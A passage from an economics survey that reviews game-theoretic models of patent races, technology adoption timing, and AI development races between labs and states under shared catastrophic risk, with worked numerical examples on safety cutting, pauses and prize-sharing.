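Other models of staged races differ mainly in how completely the follower gives up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), progress is certain, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient they are, and how far they have to go. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), progress is uncertain and both players keep trying, but the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, also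 found in a laboratory experiment that average effort was highest among tied players.

Rivals try hardest when they are level, because one more success then makes the most difference, turning an even contest into a probable win. A leader several steps ahead therefore has room to slow down without any agreement. But if it paused until the follower caught up, the most intense part of the race would begin.

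### Choosing when to adopt

AI deployment resembles the adoption of an existing technology that gets cheaper to adopt more closely than it resembles a patent race, which is about development. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) explains that a firm that waits pays less for the technology but loses profits in the meantime, some of them to a rival that has already adopted it.

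In an invented example, two banks can each buy a system that answers customers' questions. It costs 200 today, and the price falls by 20 percent a year. A bank that has it alone gains 14 a year, partly by taking customers from the other bank, which loses 3. If both have it, each gains 4. The example leaves out interest.

If the banks agreed to adopt together, they would wait until year 11, when the price is 17. Waiting another year would then save 3.4, less than the 4 that the system brings in. A bank certain of going first would adopt in year 5, when waiting another year would save 13 and cost it 14. Its rival would follow in year 8.

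But neither bank can be certain of going first. If one plans to adopt in year 5, the other does better by adopting in year 4, which gives the first bank a reason to choose year 3. The table compares leading with following in year 8.

| Year of first adoption | Price that year | Extra price compared with year 8 | Extra income from leading until year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 126 | 119 |
| 2 | 128 | 94 | 102 |
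| 3 | 102 | 69 | 85 |
| 4 | 82 | 48 | 68 |
| 5 | 66 | 32 | 51 |

The undercutting stops at year 2 because adopting first in year 1 would cost more than it brings in. Fear of the rival makes the first bank adopt three years earlier, at almost twice the price. The second bank adopts when it would have anyway, so preemption speeds up only the first deployment.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, find that the threat of preemption leaves two firms with equal payoffs, because the leader loses its advantage over the follower by adopting early. They also find that late adoption by both firms can be an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. In the example, if a bank with the system to itself gains 9 a year instead of 14, going first at any date is worse for it than both banks waiting until year 11 to adopt. Early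 adoption is still a second equilibrium, because a bank that expects the other to adopt early will want to adopt before it.

The result depends on firms being able to watch and respond to each other. Reinganum's firms commit to adoption dates in advance, so neither can preempt the other. Even so, *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* shows that identical firms with perfect information adopt one after another if each adoption makes the next one less valuable.

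A little doubt about the rival can also delay adoption. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, supposes that some firms are imitators, which never adopt first. A firm that holds back might then be an imitator, so its rival has less need to hurry. This gives even a firm that could adopt first a reason to hold back. In a simplified version of his model, suppose the payoff from following grows 80 percent as fast as the payoff from leading. A 1 percent chance that the rival is an imitator then makes both firms wait through about 40 percent of the time between the preemption date and the leader's preferred date. Hendricks thought this might explain why players in one set of experiments preempted at the first move in only 37 of 662 games.

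### When rivals wait

In the models so far, everyone knows what the technology is worth. When its value is uncertain and the firm cannot get its money back, waiting is valuable because the firm can still invest if prospects improve and avoids a loss if they do not. Economists call this the option value of waiting, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy.

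*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds option value to a patent race. Each of two firms can pay a fixed sum to start research, which gives it a constant hazard of success, while the value of the patent varies randomly. Suppose that starting costs 100, the interest rate is 5 percent, the hazard is 20 percent a year, and the patent's value has no trend and a volatility of 20 percent a year. A lone firm would break even by starting when the patent is worth 125, but under Weeds's formulas it should wait until the patent is worth 233. With a rival, one firm starts at 131 and the other at 298, so competition eliminates nearly all of the first firm's option value.

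Slower research and greater uncertainty can reverse this. With a hazard of 2 percent and a volatility of 50 percent, a lone firm starts at 1,493, while two rivals can both wait until 1,920. Each knows that if it starts, the other will soon follow, so both prefer to delay the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks for the finish. The rivals eventually start together, producing a burst of research after the long delay. Two cooperating firms would have started one project sooner and the other later.

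Firms wait together only if each is confident that the other will wait, and the early outcome remains possible. In other option models, too, rivalry can either hasten or delay investment. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, volatile demand can lead both firms to adopt at the best date for society. Mason and Weeds (2003) find that preemption can hasten investment when each firm also benefits from the other's adoption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds a disaster that would strike both players.

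Firms may also wait to learn from each other. Suppose a system costs 100 and has an even chance of being worth 300 or nothing. Going first is worth 50 on average. A firm that lets its rival go first can see whether the system works before paying for it. If coming second costs it a further 40, waiting is worth 80 on average (half of 300 − 100 − 40), so both firms would rather be second and neither adopts. If that loss is more than 100, each would rather go first. Weeds mentions a similar effect in research, where a firm may delay because its rival's work would raise its own chance of success.

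### How much competition

In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors published a model in which firms with equal technology race hard and followers are discouraged. Competition in the model is tougher when firms with equal technology earn less, however many firms there are. Tougher competition makes these level firms innovate more, because getting a step ahead lets them escape low profits. Followers innovate less, because they would earn little by catching up. Since level firms that innovate quickly don't stay level for long, tougher competition also leaves more industries with a discouraged follower.

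Some made-up rates show how these effects produce an inverted U. In the simplest version a leader stands still until its rival catches up.

| Competition | Each level firm's yearly hazard | Follower's yearly hazard | Share of time firms are level | Innovations per industry per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 30% | 75% | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 15% | 20% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Fierce | 25% | 5% | 9% | 0.09 |

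Vickers reaches a related result for a series of patent races between two firms. Intense competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition lets the two take turns in the lead. If competition in AI has no finish line, as Furman argues, a series of races models it better than a single race.

Across all these models, the direction of the effect depends on the following conditions.

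| Condition | Speed affected | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| More developers with independent chances of success | Development | First success comes sooner |
| Developers pay at the start | Development | Each equal rival spends less |
| Developers pay until somebody wins | Development | Each rival spends more |
| Rivals are level | Development | Faster |
| Follower is too far behind to take the lead | Development | Follower quits and leader slows to its solo pace |
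| Follower can leapfrog or hide its progress | Development | Race lasts longer |
| Large gain from having the technology alone | Deployment | First adoption comes earlier |
| Small gain from having the technology alone | Deployment | Both may wait |
| Doubt that the rival would go first | Deployment | Later |
| Very uncertain value and slow research | Development | Later start, then a burst |
| Follower can learn cheaply from the first mover | Deployment | Later |
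| Competition between equals gets tougher | Development | Faster up to a point, then slower |

### From firms to states

The discouragement effect depends on firms quitting when they expect to lose money. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if research is profitable for both firms whatever the other does, neither can drive the other out. A government that finds dependence on its rival intolerable is in much the same position, and it can cover its losses from taxes. China might therefore keep racing even when it is so far behind that a company would give up. Vickers also considers a player whose main aim is to stop its rival from winning, and finds that this aim gives it a strategic advantage. Either government could have this aim.

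The first country to build AI does not get a patent on it. If know-how spreads quickly, the leader has the technology to itself for only a short time, which in the bank example favours waiting. If the lead brings military dominance, being first may be worth more than any patent. States can also sabotage a rival or cut off its supplies. They have no court to enforce an agreement to wait, and they cannot form a joint venture as easily as the firms that Weeds describes.

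A country can also have several developers competing with each other. If three American developers each have a hazard of success of 10 percent a year, the average wait for the first success is 3.3 years, and a Chinese developer with the same hazard shortens it to 2.5. If there were only one American developer, the same Chinese rival would shorten the wait from ten years to five. With effort held fixed, foreign rivalry therefore speeds up development less when companies at home already compete.

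The largest omission from the patent models is the danger of the technology itself. In these models, a reckless winner harms its rivals only by taking the prize, but a state that lost a race to build dangerous AI would still be exposed to the winner's mistakes.

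## Models in which racing raises a shared risk of catastrophe

Shared danger gives every competitor a reason to go slowly, but the hazard externality makes that reason weaker than the full danger would justify. The desire to come first weakens it further. The models below combine these two effects in different ways. Most describe firms, and those from 2026 are working papers that other researchers have had little time to check.

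### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by skipping precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is just as bad.

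Suppose there are two teams, both know who is ahead, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs. The follower therefore undercuts when

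*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety that the follower will not undercut, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

With Δ at 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower would get a payoff of 0.4 by undercutting and 0.3 by letting the leader win. At 0.4 both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting. The leader wins the race in either case and would choose full safety without a rival, so the entire 60 percent risk comes from the follower's threat to overtake.

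Safety depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so the enmity is 1. The same lead of 0.2 then gives a safety of only 0.2. A policy that doubles both a country's lead and the enmity does not change the danger. This matters for export controls and other measures meant to hold a rival back.

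### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also assign each team a random capability between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. The table applies their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| Maximum capability | Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
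|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When all capabilities are known, this is because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. If the maximum capability is 1, the average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When teams know no one's capability, including their own, a team's own carelessness matters only if that team wins. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

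The third and fourth rows contain an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. When skill matters greatly, a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely among five teams than among two.

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that can see a rival close behind has to respond to it. In every row, teams that know nothing about their positions are at least as safe as any others. Armstrong and colleagues find this surprising, and it seems to count against the inspections that an agreement between states would need. But knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, though the model may also apply to states. They find that both can keep racing until disaster if each would be slow to detect that the other had stopped, or has little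 trust in the other's rationality. Inspectors who could confirm that a project had stopped without revealing how advanced it was would avoid most of the conflict between these results.

### Sharing the prize

In the Δ/*e* formula, anything that makes losing more bearable works like lower enmity. Bova and colleagues study what happens when every team pledges to give away part of the prize if it wins. If each team pledges half to causes that all of them value as highly as their own profit, enmity of 0.5 has the effect of 0.25, and a team with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If the teams value the causes less, and consider money spent on them 40 percent as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.64.

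The pledge takes effect only if every team signs, so no team gives up an advantage by signing early. Bova and colleagues find that teams often gain from joining, and gain most where the competition is most dangerous. The pledge's main weakness is that a winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

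### When a speed limit only costs

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions set a team back in the race but have no downside for society, so total safety is always best for society. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, account for the benefits that caution delays. In their model, teams copy strategies that have earned others more. Careless teams work faster than careful ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

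Suppose careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones in a race for a large prize that could be won soon. If all teams are careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly, but a team keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a setback. Carelessness is better for the group when 1.5(1 − *p*) exceeds 1, or when *p* is below 33 percent.

Individual teams stay careless at much higher risks, because a careless team that avoids a setback takes the whole prize from a careful one. If opponents are equally likely to be careful or careless, a careful team gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one, for an average of a quarter. If it avoids a setback, a careless team gets the whole prize against a careful opponent and half against a careless one, for an average of three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Careful behaviour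 therefore spreads only when 1.125(1 − *p*) is less than 0.25, which requires *p* to be above 78 percent.

A limit on careless speed helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, the limit delays benefits that are worth the risk, and above it, teams are careful without a limit. When the prize is far off, income along the way matters more than winning, and careful teams often do well without any rule. Han and colleagues find that in some of these long races, society would gain if teams took more risks.

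These percentages are too high to guide policy, because a team in the model can lose only what it has earned. The boundaries stay the same when rivals share that loss, but if a disaster could also kill people or destroy what existed before the race, a speed limit would help at far lower risks. The result more likely to hold outside the model is that a speed limit can be useful, pointless or harmful, depending on the danger, the gain in speed and the distance to the prize.

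### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the risk of a disaster, however large, would not deter states from deploying AGI first. In its game between two states, the first to deploy AGI wins a prize, but both suffer if the AGI turns out to be unsafe.

Suppose that deploying costs 8 and that the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 100, so the expected loss is 20. Going first is worth 0.8*V* − 20 − 8, where *V* is the value of the prize, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. The expected loss of 20 is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Going first is therefore better whenever *V* is above 10, however bad the disaster would be.

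| Loss to each state from a disaster | Going first beats going second if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worth it to one state if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worth it to both states together if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

When the prize lies between the first figure and the second, each state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if no state had. The paper calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the size of the disaster grows. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so it has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive.

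The conclusion depends on the rival being certain to deploy. With a prize of 20, deploying is worth −12 to a state that can deploy before its rival. Holding back is worth −20 if the rival deploys, and both states get 0 if neither deploys. Holding back is therefore better if the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 40 percent. If the disaster would cost 1,000 instead of 100, that chance has to exceed only 4 percent. A larger disaster therefore makes restraint easier to sustain when there is some chance that the rival will hold back. The paper justifies assuming that the rival will deploy on the grounds that it models a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice of whether to start one.

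Distrust of the rival's competence strengthens the incentive to race. If a state believes that its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, letting the rival go first raises its expected loss from 20 to 30. It would then deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Here a bigger potential disaster does affect the decision, because it gives the state more reason to hurry. Both states can reason this way, and each may sincerely believe that it is racing for the sake of safety.

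One remedy in the paper is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of twice the loss each state would suffer in a disaster. The author concedes that nobody could afford such a deposit and that no authority could collect it from a great power. Sharing the prize is more practical. If the loss from a disaster were 100, guaranteeing the second state about 42 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment is worthwhile for the two states together. With an equal split, neither state would gain by going first.

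### The number of competitors and their resources

The number of firms can also determine whether they race at an expected loss. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

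Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for firms when there are fewer than a critical number of them. With more firms the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This might explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on each of them to race.

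Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. This is probably because a firm that finishes today gives up its place in the race, as in Lee and Wilde's patent race. When AGI is worth having on average, faster progress by everyone makes that place more valuable, so a firm has less reason to sacrifice safety to finish at once. When AGI is a loss on average, faster progress brings the loss closer and only winning compensates for it, so a firm has more reason to sacrifice safety.

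When few developers compete, limits on computing power could therefore make AGI arrive later but with less safety work behind it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project that competes with private firms, can sometimes improve the outcome. A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may also lead its competitors to slow down.

Competitors move too quickly in all of these models, but shared danger can also lead competitors to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. Competition leads firms to deploy too early when going first brings a large advantage, and premature deployment is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and they can then deploy later than would be best for them as a group.

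### How much faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how rivalry affects the speed of AI development. In the model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

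The danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. But delay also adds risk, because the labs spend more months running systems that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, and neither racing labs nor a planner would slow down.

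Labs slow down until another month of delay no longer removes enough danger to be worth it. Gan's formula for how much danger that month must remove is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly interest rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, only interest counts against waiting. The rule therefore slows the labs until a further month would remove a hazard of just *r*, or 0.25 percent.

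A lab that slows down alone bears the whole delay to its own project but removes only its third of the danger. It therefore requires 0.75 percent, three times the 0.25 percent required under the common rule, and the extra half a percentage point is the hazard externality. Slowing down alone also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points when *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half. The total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

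| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own work | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay them by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
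| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The ideal common rule is close to a ban, since it cuts capability research to less than a thousandth of the labs' computing power. Progress continues because that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot. A rule that allows only a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than half as much.

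Rivalry for the prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Removing the prize's link to speed first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction achieved under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the link afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the link accounts for 65 percent. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the chance of the prize.

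If the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, adding labs raises the pace, because each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals from which to take the prize. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may respond by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

Labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of its benefit. If they all spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same spending on safety, the risk would be 4 percent. Gan concludes that audits such as those in the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race. In *Cooperating against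 Catastrophe*, two firms may likewise keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

### Open publication and slowing down alone

Open source removes both causes of excessive speed if every lab publishes its findings about capability at once. No lab can then gain a lead by moving faster. Each lab's work also advances the whole industry, so a lab that slows down delays every lab and reduces the danger in the same proportion. The labs choose the same pace as they would under the common rule, without enforcement.

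In practice, labs release their work late and keep some of it private, which restores part of the advantage of being ahead. Gan's result also applies only to labs that share their work. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, but publication by American companies would speed up Chinese developers that publish nothing. Between states, the same logic would require both sides to publish, while secrecy and export controls are meant to do the opposite.

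Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three labs adopts the rule's pace alone, its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. With three labs and a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up if one lab slowed slightly. With only two labs, Gan's formula implies that the other always slows down a little too, at least when the two start level. If one of two rival states slowed slightly, the other might therefore slow by a smaller amount.

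### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months is an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chooses *κ* so that racing labs take that long, and the model then produces the 69 months. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a lab's chances, and the results depend heavily on it. If the effect were half as strong as assumed, three racing labs would take 29 months with a 49 percent risk, and if it were twice as strong, they would take 15 months with an 81 percent risk.

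The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from the same scenario. It is far above the medians of 5 to 10 percent in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, though those surveys do not assume a race at full speed. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and the rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize accounts for an average of 44 percent of that gap. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, interest and the hazard externality would make labs go faster than the scenario assumes even without a prize.

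The model also fails to reproduce the assumed pace if the whole period would take less than about 13 months at full speed. Each month at a given stage is then so dangerous that moving through it quickly is safer than moving slowly. With *κ* left at its original value, labs in a 9-month or 12-month race spend as much on capability as they can.

The common rule may be worse for society than it looks, because the labs' objective leaves out both revenue from customers and the benefits that people get from AI. Four extra years of waiting therefore cost only interest, whereas in Jones's model everyone would miss the growth that AI brings during those years. A planner who counted that growth would choose a faster pace than Gan's rule, but counting deaths outside the industry would be a reason to go more slowly.

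A race between two states has fewer competitors than Gan's main case, which lowers the risk, but the prize may be larger because it includes security as well as profit. With three labs and everything else unchanged, raising the prize from half to three quarters of what is at stake pushes capability research to its limit of 95 percent and the risk to 81 percent. Lowering the prize to a quarter reduces research to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. How fast two governments would race therefore depends heavily on how much they value being first.

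## Models of whether a state would pause while its rival can continue

Part of the argument against pausing is that a state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If that is true, the United States would have no reason to stop even if China were certain to keep a promise to stop. In several game theory models, two states choose between going ahead and holding back, and in each model the claim is false if a catastrophe is bad enough or likely enough.

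### A two-state example

In this invented example, two equally capable states each choose whether to race to build a powerful AI or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. If both pause, each expects 0.5, because safe AI arrives eventually and each is equally likely to get it first. A state that races alone always builds it first but creates a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to be first, and their separate 15 percent risks combine to about 28 percent.

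| This state | Rival | Expected payoff to this state |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15*C* |
| Races | Races | 0.36 − 0.28*C* |

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15*C* exceeds 0.5, or when *C* is below 2.33. Against a rival that races, racing is better when *C* is below 2.83. The claim is therefore true when *C* is below 2.33, because racing is then better whatever the rival does. When *C* is above 2.83, pausing is better even if the rival races. Between the two values, the game is a stag hunt, and each state does what it expects the other to do. At a *C* of 2.5, a state should pause only if it sees more than a 63 percent chance that its rival will pause. At 2.7, that threshold falls to 24 percent.

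*C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe loss. If *C* is 0, losing to the rival is as bad as a catastrophe, as in Katzke and Futerman's example of a Chinese superintelligence, so racing is always best. If *C* is 2.33, losing is 30 percent as bad as a catastrophe, relative to winning. In this example, anyone who thinks losing is worse than that should race even if the rival is certain to stop.

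The thresholds move a long way when the other numbers change.

| Change to the example | Racing is best whatever the rival does | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| None | *C* below 2.33 | *C* above 2.83 |
| Each racer brings a 5 percent risk | *C* below 9 | *C* above 9.5 |
| Each racer brings a 30 percent risk | *C* below 0.67 | *C* above 1.17 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.5 | *C* below 0.67 | *C* above 0.92 |

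Making second place half as good as winning lowers the first threshold as much as doubling the risk does.

### When one side would pause alone

A state that pauses alone always loses in this example, but it can still win in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states compete to build superintelligence, and one may have a lead. A state that races skips some precautions, which moves it forward by 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead, and luck matters more when the parameter σ is larger. A state that races alone against an equal wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 percent when σ is 0.2. Since a state that "pauses" in this model may still finish first, its choice is closer to pacing than to a complete stop.

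Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds":

- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

The table applies their formulas to several cases. The winner's advantage is 1 if a safe loss is worth nothing, and 0.7 if it is worth 0.3.

| Lead | σ | Winner's advantage | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
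|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | *C* below 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 | Never | Above 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | *C* below 1.7 | 1.7 to 2.7 | Never | Above 2.7 |

A small lead makes a joint pause harder to start because the follower has much to gain by breaking it. With a lead of 0.1, racing against a leader that pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent. A lead of 0.2 exceeds the 0.15 that racing adds, so a leader that pauses alone still wins 62 percent of the time. If the leader fears a catastrophe enough, it accepts those odds and pauses while the follower keeps racing. This is the only case in which a state pauses while its rival continues, and it requires a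 large lead and no trust between the states.

States are more willing to pause when luck plays a larger role or the prize is smaller. When σ doubles, racing gives a state less of an advantage, so a lower *C* is enough to make both states pause.

At parity, the trust range runs up to 8.9, compared with 2.83 in the first example, mainly because Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's carelessness as a source of danger. Under this assumption, a second racer adds no risk, so a state whose rival is already racing has little safety reason to stay out. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the first finished superintelligence. If every project is dangerous while it is under way, 2.83 is the better guide, and a very cautious state would stop sooner.

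The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys, one of which found that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same *C* and let each choose only once. They think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because experts and the public are more worried than they were. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and summits from 2023 to 2025, which are a weak guide to the value Washington or Beijing would put on *C*. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

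### What the winner would get

Katzke and Futerman argue for a trust dilemma without relying on an estimate of *C*. They accept the racers' premise that winning would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes winning less attractive. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones. Keeping spies out would not remove the danger of war, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack.

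In the two-state example, all of these dangers lower the payoff from racing alone. That payoff is 0.7 when *C* is 1, so the dangers would have to reduce it by more than 0.2 for a joint pause to be better. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how large the dangers are. Their result depends on both governments preferring joint restraint to winning, but a leader who expects to control the system personally may see the concentration of power as a benefit.

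*Against racing to AGI* questions how much a state would gain by winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, since a state still does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The dangers of a joint race are therefore not enough to defeat the argument for racing, unless they make a joint race worse than holding back alone. The case against racing also needs a reason to think a lone racer would get less than 4.

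One such reason is that no single advance may be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a state at level 29 could still defend itself. They doubt that anyone could gain such a large lead, because each further advance from more computing power costs more than the last, and a follower can train its models on the answers of the leader's models or steal those models. On a five-point scale of security, where only a 5 would keep out a determined great power, they put AI companies at 2 or 3.

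If catching up is that easy, a state loses less by being overtaken. Someone who fears both a quick Chinese catch-up and a permanent American defeat has to believe that catching up will later become impossible, for example because an intelligence explosion puts the next leader too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI that designs better training methods could have that effect.

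### Letting safety catch up

In the models described so far, each state chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each player develops at a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both players are at or below the threshold, but once either is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A unit of a player's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and a unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β.

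Suppose the players are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their capability rises at *g* and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard. Racing therefore brings extra growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), and pacing is better for both when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard, which may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. If the condition fails, no agreement to pace can last, because either player can guarantee itself a higher payoff by racing than it would get from pacing.

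A second limit applies when the rival always races. A leader at the threshold that slows down to stay safe for a while gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress reduces the leader's profit at the same rate whatever the leader does. Racing therefore makes sense up to a higher hazard against a rival that races than against one that paces.

For illustration, let safety advance at half of full speed, α be 20 percent a year and β be 10 percent.
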